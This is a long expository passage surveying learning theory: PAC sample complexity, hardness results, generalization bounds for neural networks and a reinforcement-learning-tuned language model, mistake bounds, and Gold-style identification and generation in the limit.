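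Apart from constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of log(1/ε). Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed this factor with a learner that needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which matches the lower bound. The learner trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. The vote fails only where many classifiers are wrong together, and the design makes this rare. If one classifier is wrong on a large region, many examples outside its training data fall in that region, and another classifier that fits those examples will seldom err there. The vote may be a rule outside the original class.

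*Extending Generalization Theory to Address Phenomena in Contemporary Machine Learning*, an Institute for Advanced Study tutorial, notes in its abstract that learners often need much less data than this worst-case theory predicts. For large neural networks, the bounds are usually vacuous.

### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic setting, the learner only has to come within ε of the error rate of the best hypothesis in the class, but this takes more data. The learner can't discard a hypothesis after one error, so it has to compare error rates, and the random fluctuation in an error rate measured on m examples shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m.

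By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate of a fixed hypothesis on m examples differs from its risk by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). If every hypothesis in the class has an error rate within ε/2 of its risk, the one with the fewest errors has a risk within ε of the lowest in the class. By the union bound, (2/ε²)·(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples are enough to ensure this with probability at least 1 − δ. For the conjunctions over 20 attributes, this is about 20,500 examples instead of 500.

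When no hypothesis is perfect, a class is still learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the required sample size as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², to within constant factors. Halving ε therefore takes four times as much data, compared with about twice as much when some hypothesis is perfect.

A class can lack a perfect hypothesis because the labels are noisy, or because the true rule is too complicated for the class. For instance, a detailed medical scan might fully determine whether an abnormality is present, even though no rule in the class captures how. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that whether noise-free labels bring back the smaller sample size depends on the diameter of the class. The diameter is the largest number of inputs on which two of the class's rules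 disagree. Earlier work showed that if it is infinite, as it is for thresholds on a continuous scale, the sample still has to grow as 1/ε², because the labels of many rare inputs can look just like noise to a learner that sees hardly any of them twice.

If the diameter is a finite number K, the required sample size grows only as 1/ε. Ben-David and colleagues reduce the earlier upper bound from K to K^(1/3), ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d and δ. For thresholds on a gauge with 1,000 possible readings, K is 1,000 and K^(1/3) is 10. Their learner memorizes the labels it has seen and chooses a rule from the class for the other inputs. They also construct classes for which no learner can do substantially better.

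### More than two labels

When a factory sorts parts into ten grades instead of two, the DS dimension replaces the VC dimension for determining whether a class can be learned. Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced it in 2014. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a finite collection of labelings where, for each labeling and each input, another labeling in the collection differs on that input alone. With two labels, such a collection has to contain every labeling, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

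By 2022 researchers knew that a hypothesis class for multiclass learning is learnable exactly when its DS dimension d is finite, but their upper bound on the sample size grew as d^1.5 while the lower bound grew as d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) closed this gap. When some hypothesis in the class makes no errors, 9.64·(d + log(2/δ))/ε examples are enough to learn with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and this is optimal up to a constant factor. If d is 100 and ε and δ are both 5%, this is about 20,000 examples. The result holds even if there are infinitely many possible labels.

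The proof concerns a learner that knows the labels of all but one of n inputs and has to predict the last. For each input i, the labelings of the n inputs that the class allows are grouped so that those in the same group agree on everything except input i. The learner has a choice to make only if the group has more than one member. If a group of k labelings counts as k − 1 choices, the density of the class is the total number of choices, over all inputs, divided by the number of labelings. Earlier work had shown that a learner can spread its errors so evenly that its error rate is at most about the density, rounded up, divided by n. The remaining step was to prove Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's conjecture that the density is at most a constant times d.

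Pabbaraju proved that the density is at most d, using a linear algebra argument that treats labels as numbers. Another 2026 result implies that if there are W labelings, every function of the labelings can be expressed using W products of powers of labels, each involving at most d of the inputs. The products that don't involve input i are constant on every group for that input and are linearly independent, so there are at most as many of them as there are groups. The number of products that do involve input i is therefore at least W minus the number of groups, which is the number of choices at that input. Since each of the W products involves at most d inputs, the total number of choices over all inputs is at most d·W. Dividing by W gives the bound on the density.

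When no hypothesis is perfect, the required sample size is, up to logarithms, d/ε + (N + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the DS dimension and N is the Natarajan dimension, an older measure that is never larger than d. The DS dimension term therefore grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε². With two labels, a class of finite dimension always allows compression to a fixed size. Pabbaraju found that with more labels, some such classes need a size that grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

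### Enough data, too much computation

All of these bounds assume that the learner can find a suitable hypothesis. For conjunctions, the learner can do this quickly by deleting requirements, but the task is much harder for a slightly richer class. Suppose a part is sound if it meets every requirement on at least one of three lists. This rule is called a three-term DNF formula. There are at most 27²⁰ such formulas over 20 attributes, so about 1,380 examples are enough at the 5% levels.

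Finding a formula that fits the examples, however, is as hard as the 3-coloring problem, which asks whether the points of a network can be colored with three colors so that points joined by a line get different colors. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a vast family of problems for which researchers have found none in decades of trying. Servedio explains how to turn it into a learning problem. Each point becomes an attribute. For each point, we add a positive example with "no" for that attribute and "yes" for all others. For each line, we add a negative example with "no" for the two points it joins and "yes" for all others.

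Suppose one of the three lists accepts the positive examples of two points. It can't require a "yes" for either point, or a "no" for anything, so it also accepts the example that has a "no" for exactly those two. That example is negative if a line joins the points, so each list can cover only points with no lines between them, just like a color. A formula that fits all the examples therefore gives a valid coloring, and vice versa. So unless NP-complete problems have fast randomized algorithms, no polynomial-time learner can learn three-term DNF formulas if its output must also be a three-term DNF formula.

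A learner can avoid this difficulty by outputting a different kind of rule. Every three-term DNF formula is equivalent, by the distributive law, to a 3-CNF formula, which is a list of conditions, all of which a part must meet. Each condition offers at most three alternatives, such as "coated or not magnetic or heavy", and there are 9,920 such conditions over 20 attributes. If the learner treats each condition as a new attribute, it can start with the full list and delete every condition that some sound part violates, as it does for conjunctions. This takes polynomial time, but the sample bound rises from about 1,380 to about 138,000 because there are far more 3-CNF formulas than three-term DNF formulas.

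Changing the form of the hypothesis does not help with some other classes. Valiant remarked in 1984 that good ciphers imply the existence of functions that are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant used this idea to prove hardness results for specific classes that hold whatever form the hypothesis takes.

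One argument uses RSA, a widely used cipher. Anyone can encrypt a number x by computing the remainder of x³ after division by a public number N, the product of two secret primes. With the toy value N = 5 × 11 = 55, the message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 leaves a remainder of 13. Someone who knows the primes can work out that the decryption exponent is 27, and 13²⁷ leaves a remainder of 7, the original message. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the primes can still encrypt any number of messages, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a labeled example of the decryption function. A fast learner could use these examples to build a program that decrypts new messages, which would break the cipher.

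Kearns and Valiant then made the function simpler without making it easier to learn. Most of the work of decryption is repeated squaring, which requires no secret, so they added the squares to the input. A logical formula of moderate size can do the rest. If the cipher is secure, no polynomial-time learner can learn all such formulas. Related arguments extend this result to finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, and to shallow circuits whose units each take a majority vote of their inputs.

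If some weighted-sum rule fits every example, linear programming finds one quickly. But Servedio reports that if the best such rule fits only 99% of the examples, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find one that fits even 51%. This result holds unless P = NP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

All of these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could find a fitting rule in any reasonable class, so an unconditional proof of hardness would also prove that P ≠ NP. Such assumptions can turn out to be false. In 2014 Daniely and two colleagues derived several hardness results from a new assumption about random logical puzzles, but other researchers soon refuted that assumption. Later work recovered similar results from assumptions that have held up better.

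The results also depend on requiring the learner to succeed for every distribution. Servedio gives the example of DNF formulas whose number of terms is polynomial in n, the number of attributes. If all inputs are equally likely, a term with many conditions is almost never satisfied, so a learner can ignore it and, at a fixed error level, run in time about n^(log n). For arbitrary distributions, the best algorithm that Servedio reports takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n.

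## Error bounds for large neural networks

Training a large neural network usually finds a hypothesis that fits the examples, but the VC bounds on its risk are vacuous. This means that they are true but add nothing to what was known in advance, such as that the error rate is at most 100%.

A network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues prove that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on any n inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. Such a network with about 103,000 weights can therefore fit any labels on these images, so its VC dimension is at least 50,000. For an error level of 5%, the upper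 bound by Blumer and colleagues then requires at least 64 million examples.

### Networks that fit random labels

Training can use enough of this capacity to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A network with 1.65 million weights matched the labels of 100% of its training images both times. On new images, it was right 86% of the time after training on true labels and 10% of the time, no better than chance, after training on random ones. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95% of about a million random labels.

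A bound that depends only on the class of networks, the training method and the number of examples has the same value in both experiments. With random labels, the risk was 90 percentage points above the training error, so a valid bound must allow a gap that large. It must therefore allow the same gap with the true labels, although the actual gap there was only 14 points. This rules out useful bounds from the VC dimension alone or from uniform stability, which is the most that replacing one training example can change the result on any dataset.

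Regularization, a group of techniques that discourage complicated solutions, did not account for the difference either. Two such techniques raised the network's accuracy on new images by only 3 points, to 89%.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that none of this contradicts the VC theorem, because a learner can do well on a particular distribution without a guarantee for every distribution. They also explain why bounds on the gap between training error and risk are ill suited to networks that fit their data perfectly. If label noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong on 10% of inputs, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however large the sample.

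### The limits of uniform convergence

The VC bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires the training error to be close to the risk for every hypothesis in the class at once. After the random-label experiments, many researchers tried to save this approach by limiting the class to networks that training is likely to produce, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values.

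Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that error bounds for neural networks can get worse as training data grows. They trained five-layer networks to recognize handwritten digits, adjusting the weights after every example. The more examples they used, the further the weights moved from their starting values. The growth rates they measured imply that ten times as much data cuts the error on new images to about 37% of its former value but makes the bounds nearly five times as large. The problem was less severe when each adjustment used a larger batch of examples.

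Nagarajan and Kolter then proved a more general limit for three constructed learning problems, one with only a linear classifier. They shrank the class as far as possible, to the hypotheses that training outputs on typical samples, all with a test error of at most ε. Even for this class, uniform convergence gives a bound of at least 1 − ε. If ε is 5%, the true gap between training and test error is at most 5 points, but the bound is at least 95 points.

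For the bound to be that high, the class must contain a hypothesis that is almost always right on new inputs but wrong on nearly all of some typical training sample. Training would produce this hypothesis only from a different sample. Nagarajan and Kolter describe the learned boundaries as simple overall, with microscopic irregularities that depend on the sample. These irregularities hardly affect the risk, but a bound that covers all the hypotheses at once must account for them.

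The "may" in the paper's title is appropriate because the proof covers particular constructed problems and leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularization.

### Weighting hypotheses by description length

Dividing the permitted failure probability δ unequally among the hypotheses can give a useful bound without restricting the class. The union bound for a finite class uses equal shares, but unequal shares also work if they are chosen before seeing the data and add up to at most δ.

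A binary code is a convenient way to choose the shares. Each hypothesis has its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If C is the length of a hypothesis's string, the weights 2^(−C) add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Each hypothesis gets a failure probability of δ·2^(−C).

By Hoeffding's inequality, the risk of a fixed hypothesis exceeds its error rate on m i.i.d. examples by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ·2^(−C) and solving for t gives the bound:

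With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every hypothesis has risk at most its training error plus √((C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The bound doesn't include the VC dimension, and the hypothesis class can be infinite. Because the bound holds for all hypotheses simultaneously, the learner can use any method to search for one.

But C has to be very small. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, keeping the penalty to 10 points limits the description to about 1,440 bits, or one bit for every 35 examples. Listing the 1.65 million weights of the CIFAR-10 network at 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits, which gives a penalty of about 1,900 points.

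Unlike the VC dimension, description length can distinguish between the two experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them will almost certainly have a description about that long or longer, which makes the penalty more than 100 percentage points. A network that has found a real pattern may have a much shorter description.

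Description length depends on the chosen language, and this bound holds for any code fixed in advance, including one that gives the shortest strings to the most complicated networks. The bound therefore doesn't prove that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and Sterkenburg and colleagues say such a proof is missing from current explanations of deep learning. The bound works because at most 2^C hypotheses can have strings of length C, so it still depends on a class being small. It is useful only if the chosen code gives a short string to a network that fits the data.

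### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single hypotheses to probability distributions over hypotheses. We choose a distribution P, called the prior, before seeing the data. Training then produces a second distribution, Q, and each prediction uses a hypothesis drawn at random from Q. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over hypotheses h drawn from Q. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives a standard version in which the average risk exceeds the average training error by at most √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m).

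If Q always selects the same hypothesis and the prior assigns that hypothesis probability 2^(−C), the divergence is C·ln 2, and the bound matches the description-length bound apart from a small term. A broader Q can lower the penalty when a network works equally well after small random changes to its weights, because those weights don't need to be specified precisely.

Bazinet and colleagues credit Dziugaite and Roy (2017) with popularizing this approach for neural networks with randomized weights. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) applied compression bounds to language models by restricting training to a small number of adjustable values. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, object that such compression makes the models substantially worse.

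A learner needs much less compression if it changes only the instructions it gives to an existing model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) searched for a prompt that makes a language model detect hate speech. The prior was the probability that a language model assigns to each prompt. With 160 examples and 90% confidence, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had an error bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. A much longer prompt made fewer errors in training, but its bound was 163%, partly because the search had tried it on fewer examples.

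### A bound for a model with four billion weights

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained useful bounds for a far larger learned system. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, and trained it further by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answers. The model generates answers, and training makes the ones that pass the check more likely. Zhu and colleagues treated the original model as given and described only the change that their training made to it, rather than trying to compress the model itself.

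They first trained a "teacher", using a standard method that adds a relatively small set of new weights to the model. They then trained a "student", a copy of the original model with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the network. The student generated its own answers, and training moved its probability for each word or word fragment closer to the teacher's. Finally, they rounded each adjustable number to one of five values. For mathematics, the complete update took 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. This includes 80 bits to specify the five values and 4 to specify how many values there are.

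Using a teacher does not increase the penalty, because the bound covers every possible student, no matter how the researchers found that student. Without a teacher, the bounds on accuracy were 15% lower on average.

A language model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. To apply the bound, Zhu and colleagues separated this randomness from the model. They drew a random number for every possible next word, added it to the model's score for that word, and picked the word with the highest total. With a suitable distribution for the random numbers, this gives every word the same probability as before. The question, the random numbers and the update now fully determine the answer, and neither the question nor the random numbers depend on the update.

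Their theorem covers m training questions with n answers to each. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update has an expected accuracy of at least its measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√n)·√((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

The term 2·ln C accounts for marking where the description ends, and 1/√n accounts for the randomness of the answers. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training questions, with 64 answers to each. Using this sample adds 2.2 points to the penalty at 95% confidence. The table shows the theorem's total penalty for each of their four domains.

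| Domain | Training questions | Size of update (bits) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These figures are consistent with the reported results, in which the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is still 9 to 51 points above the original model's, so memorizing the training questions can't explain the whole improvement. The students retained 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

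With this many questions, the theorem gives a low penalty only if the update is small. In mathematics, the limited number of questions accounts for 7.7 of the 10.9 points. If we allow 7 points for this penalty, 2m·t² is 2 × 456,285 × 0.07², or about 4,470. Subtracting the small terms and dividing by ln 2 leaves about 6,400 bits for the update. Allowing 8 points raises the limit to about 8,400 bits. An update with a million 16-bit numbers would have a penalty of about 350 points, and reducing that to 8 points would require about 870 million questions.

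### What the bound assumes

The bound shows that a small change to an already capable model improved its accuracy on new questions as well as on the training questions. It does not explain how the original model acquired its abilities, because the code takes that model's four billion weights as known and the calculation does not count them.

The theorem also requires the code to be independent of the training questions. The mathematics questions come from a collection published in 2024, and the original model dates from February 2026, so its earlier training may have included some of them. If it did, the code depends on the questions, and the theorem does not strictly apply.

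The guarantee covers average accuracy on new questions from the same source. The database task has 16,583 databases with about 153 questions for each. The bound applies to new questions from this mix, and a company's own database may be quite different. Zhu and colleagues note that their bounds do not hold if the mix of questions changes, and that nobody has shown that much larger models can tolerate such extreme compression.

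### Why not just test the model?

A held-out test gives a tighter guarantee with much less work. If the researchers had set aside 4,096 mathematics questions, less than 1% of the total, Hoeffding's inequality would have guaranteed an accuracy within 1.9 points of the test result at 95% confidence. The compression bound's penalty is 10.9 points. The test would also have worked for the teacher, which is more accurate than the student but far too large to compress.

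Unlike the simple test guarantee, compression bounds remain valid however many models the researchers compare. But a union bound corrects the test guarantee for multiple comparisons. With 1,000 candidates fixed in advance and the same 4,096 questions, the margin grows only from 1.9 to 3.5 points.

Defenders of generalization bounds mostly accept this but argue that the bounds serve another purpose. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive a bound from the number of internal features a language model uses. They concede that a plain Hoeffding bound would be numerically tighter but say it would provide "no structural insight". Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, similarly say that a held-out test measures performance after the fact, whereas a good theory would predict when learning works and help people design better methods.

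This is a reasonable defense of the research, but it doesn't give an engineer with plenty of data a reason to prefer the looser bound. A compression bound also helps explain generalization only in the compressed model, so the result for the student doesn't explain why the teacher generalizes.

### Bounds for models that resist compression

Bazinet and colleagues show how to transfer a bound from a simple model to a complicated one. Whenever the complicated model gives a wrong answer, either the simple model is wrong too or the two models disagree. The complicated model's risk is therefore at most the simple model's risk plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires new inputs but no labels, which are usually harder to get.

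Suppose a compressed model has a training error of 3% and a penalty of 4 points, and disagrees with the full model on 2% of 10,000 new inputs. Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 points because the number of inputs is limited. If each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, the full model's risk is at most 10.2% with 90% confidence. Bazinet and colleagues computed such non-vacuous bounds for image classifiers and for language models that classify product reviews, without changing the models or their training. The method works only if some simple model closely matches the full model's predictions.

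Another approach considers only the weight settings that training passes through. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most of these bounds have the same form, in which the penalty is the square root of a sum divided by the number of examples. One term in the sum measures the shape of the training path. For example, researchers can connect the settings with the shortest possible network of lines and add up powers of the lines' lengths, which gives a low value if the settings are close together.

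Another term measures how strongly the path depends on the training data. It is needed because the data determine the path, whereas a code can be fixed in advance. Leroux and colleagues report that nobody has a usable bound on this term for the training methods used in practice. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) replaces the term with a stability assumption, which limits how much the set of visited settings can change when some training examples change. This makes the bounds computable, but the assumption needs its own justification.

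The new bounds also shrink slowly, in proportion to the cube root of the stability parameter. With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and a parameter as small as 1/50,000, one of the bounds is at least 11 points, even before adding the term for the shape of the path. That bound limits only the average gap over training samples, so it gives no confidence level for a particular sample.

### No bound can be tight everywhere

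Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every training method and every data distribution. They prove that no bound for large networks can be uniformly tight if it depends only on the hypothesis class, the training sample and the learned hypothesis.

Suppose 1,000 photographs are equally likely to appear, a class of networks can label them in every possible way, and a fair coin toss decides each photograph's true label. A training sample of 500 draws then leaves out at least 500 of the photographs.

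One training method happens to favor the true labeling and outputs it, so its risk is 0. Another picks at random among all the labelings that fit the sample, so it gets about half of the missing photographs wrong and its risk is about 25% or more. In both cases, the output is a random labeling that fits the sample. A formula that uses only the sample and the output can't distinguish between the two cases, so its estimate is off by at least about 12.5 points in one of them. If the estimate has to be a valid upper bound in both, it is about 25 points too high for the first method.

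If the VC dimension is d and the sample has n examples, where n is at most d/2, the unavoidable error is about (d − n)/(4d). The proof does not rely on unusual inputs, and the failure occurs for a large share of the combinations of training method and true labeling.

Once the code is fixed, the description-length bound is valid for every distribution, but it must be loose for some methods, such as one that outputs a correct network with a very long description. The bounds by Zhu and colleagues are fairly tight because a small change to their starting model happens to be enough for their four tasks.

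A formula that also takes the training method into account can do better, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that it has limits too. Their example uses rules that multiply each number in the input by a fixed coefficient, add up the results and output the remainder after division by 11. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a learned rule is either perfect or wrong on 91% of inputs. A method can be biased toward some of these rules and succeed when the true rule is among them. But when there are too few examples to identify the rule, other rules can produce the same data, and the method then outputs a wrong one. Even with complete knowledge of the method, no formula is guaranteed a 60% chance of coming within 45 percentage points of the true risk, while choosing between 0% and 91% by coin toss achieves this half the time.

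Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks should state the distributions or training methods for which it is tight. They acknowledge that uniform tightness may not matter to other researchers, because it is often easy to check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained model.

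## Guarantees without probability for rules, automata and programs

The bounds for neural networks all assume that examples are drawn at random from one distribution. Other guarantees don't need this assumption and hold for every sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary chooses to cause as many errors as possible. They limit the total number of mistakes or ensure that the learner finds exactly the right rule. Researchers have developed them furthest for symbolic hypotheses, such as logical rules, automata and programs.

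### Counting mistakes

Suppose parts arrive one at a time. The learner predicts whether each part is sound and then finds out the right answer. The halving algorithm starts with a list of all the hypotheses in the class H and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. After each mistake, it deletes every hypothesis that was also wrong, which is at least half of the list. If the problem is realizable, the true rule always stays on the list. After M mistakes, the list therefore has at least one member and at most |H|/2^M, which gives the bound:

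In the realizable case, the halving algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes on any sequence of inputs.

For the 3²⁰ conjunctions over 20 attributes, this is 31 mistakes, however many parts the factory makes. The algorithm doesn't need to store 3.5 billion rules. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) shows that for a family of formulas that includes conjunctions, the majority vote matches the simple learner that deletes requirements. That learner starts with 40 requirements and at first rejects every part. The first sound part removes 20 requirements, and every later mistake removes at least one more, so it makes at most 21 mistakes.

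The smallest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension of the class. Its definition uses a tree with an input at each branching point and branches labelled "yes" and "no". The class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some hypothesis in it gives all the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters.

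An opponent can force that many mistakes by presenting the input at the top of the tree, declaring the learner's prediction wrong, and moving down the matching branch. The answers always fit some hypothesis, so the problem remains realizable. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) credits Littlestone with an algorithm that never makes more mistakes than this. For each input, it divides the remaining hypotheses into those that predict "yes" and those that predict "no", then follows the group with the higher dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the whole, because their trees could then be joined under the current input into a deeper one. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

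For threshold rules on a gauge with 1,000 possible readings, the Littlestone dimension is 9, and binary search makes at most that many mistakes. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives the exact value for intervals, which is 18 on the same gauge. It also shows that the obvious method, which rejects everything until the first sound part appears and then searches for each end of the interval separately, is not always optimal. With seven readings, an opponent can force this method into five mistakes, while the best learner makes at most four.

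*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) proves that threshold rules on a continuous scale have infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose a part is sound if it is thinner than some limit between 0 and 1 mm. The opponent first presents a part of 0.5 mm. If the learner accepts it, the opponent declares it faulty and presents one of 0.25 mm. If the learner rejects it, the opponent declares it sound and presents one of 0.75 mm. Each answer halves the range of possible limits but always leaves some, so the learner can be wrong every time, however long this continues.

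Yet 74 random examples are enough to learn this class to within 5% error with 95% confidence, because random parts seldom fall in the shrinking range around the true limit, where the opponent always chooses them. Rounding the limit to 64 bits also removes the problem, since halving then makes at most 64 mistakes.

An infinite class can also be easy to learn. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of the class of rules that each accept exactly one point on the line, which has Littlestone dimension 1. The learner rejects every point until its first mistake, which reveals the accepted point.

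A mistake bound does not limit how late the last mistake can come. The learner of conjunctions may make 20 mistakes in its first week and its last one ten years later, when a rare kind of part first appears.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

If every hypothesis sometimes errs, halving can delete them all. Theorists then compare the learner's mistake count with that of the hypothesis that made the fewest mistakes on the same sequence, as *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) describes. The difference between the two counts is the learner's regret.

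The learner has to randomize. Otherwise an opponent who can work out its predictions can make every one of them wrong, although either "always yes" or "always no" must be right at least half the time. A standard method gives each hypothesis the same initial weight and multiplies the weight by a fixed factor below 1 whenever the hypothesis errs. For each input, the learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to the weights and copies its prediction. When the learner is likely to err, much of the weight is on hypotheses that err, so the total weight falls sharply. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best hypothesis, and this limits how often the learner errs. With a suitable factor, the method guarantees:

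On any sequence of T inputs, the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most √(T·ln|H| / 2).

For the conjunctions and 10,000 parts, the regret is at most about 331 mistakes, or 3.3 percentage points. For a million parts, it is at most about 3,300, or 0.33 points. Dividing the bound by T gives √(ln|H| / 2T), the same expression as for choosing the best of |H| hypotheses from T i.i.d. examples. However, the regret bound covers only the inputs in the sequence and doesn't limit the risk on later ones. Schurz's meta-induction relies on a guarantee of this kind, with prediction methods in place of hypotheses. Infinite classes have a similar guarantee if their Littlestone dimension is finite.

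### Identification in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can find exactly the right hypothesis from examples presented in any order. He studied languages, which in this theory are sets of strings. The learner sees strings from an unknown language one at a time, and every string in the language appears at least once. After each string, the learner guesses which language in a given class is the right one. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some finite point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It identifies a class if it does this for every language in the class and every order of presentation.

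Gold proved that this is often impossible. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, states the central result in this form:

No learner can identify, from positive examples alone, a class that contains an infinite chain of ever larger languages together with their union.

For example, let L₁ contain only the string a, L₂ contain a and aa, and so on, and let the union contain every string of a's. An opponent presents the string a repeatedly until the learner guesses L₁, then mixes in aa until the learner guesses L₂, and so on. If the learner never guesses the current language, the opponent keeps presenting strings from that language forever, and the learner fails on it. Otherwise, the learner sees every string of a's but never settles on the union.

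Each of these languages is very simple. Johnson stresses that the difficulty comes from how the languages in a class are related, not from the complexity of any one of them. A class with only one language is trivial to learn, however intricate its grammar, and so is an infinite class in which no two languages share a string. He corrects several writers on language acquisition who thought otherwise. The theorem covers every learner, including those with biases or memory limits, which some of these writers assumed it excluded.

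Negative examples make identification much easier. The learner can list the candidate languages and always guess the first one that fits all the examples so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of the true one eventually conflicts with some example, so the learner reaches the true one and stays there. Positive examples alone can never rule out a candidate that contains the true language and more. According to Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the context-sensitive languages, a rich class, are learnable from positive and negative examples. Even the regular languages, which finite automata can recognize, are not learnable from positive examples alone.

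Successful learners generally can't tell that they have succeeded. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two candidate languages, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner that guesses "even length" until a string of odd length appears, and then switches, identifies either language in the limit. But if the true language contains only strings of even length, the learner can never rule out that one of odd length will come next, so it can never announce that it has finished.

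### Generating valid strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm can solve an easier task than naming the language, for every countable list of infinite candidate languages and any order of the examples. The learner outputs a string after each example. It succeeds if, from some finite point on, all its outputs belong to the true language and haven't appeared among the examples.

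Arithmetic progressions show why generation is easier than identification. Suppose each candidate is a sequence of equally spaced whole numbers that continues forever, either upward only or in both directions. If 5 and 12 are in the true sequence, so are 19, 26 and 33. The learner can keep adding 7 and never be wrong. Yet an opponent can prevent it from identifying the sequence, because a later example may always show that the sequence extends lower than it seemed.

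The general proof uses what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical languages. A candidate is critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. At step t, the algorithm takes the last critical language among the first t candidates and outputs a new string from it.

Each candidate listed before the true language K either contains all of K or lacks some string of K and is ruled out when that string appears. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so from some step on K is critical. Every later critical language is a subset of K, because each critical language is a subset of the critical languages before it. The algorithm therefore eventually takes its strings from K or from a subset of K, though it never determines which.

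This guarantees that the outputs are valid, but not that they are varied. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the true language is the set of positive integers, a generator can succeed by outputting only new powers of 10. To measure breadth, researchers rank the strings of the language by importance and count how many of the first n the generator outputs before they appear as examples. The lower density is the share that the generator can still guarantee as n grows. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes that the original algorithm can have a lower density of zero.

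Better algorithms guarantee a density of 1/2 for every list of candidates. No deterministic generator can do better, because an opponent can claim half of the strings by always presenting the most important one that neither side has yet produced. Cai and colleagues give a simpler algorithm that reaches 1/2. They also prove that a randomized generator can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the opponent must fix the order of the examples in advance.

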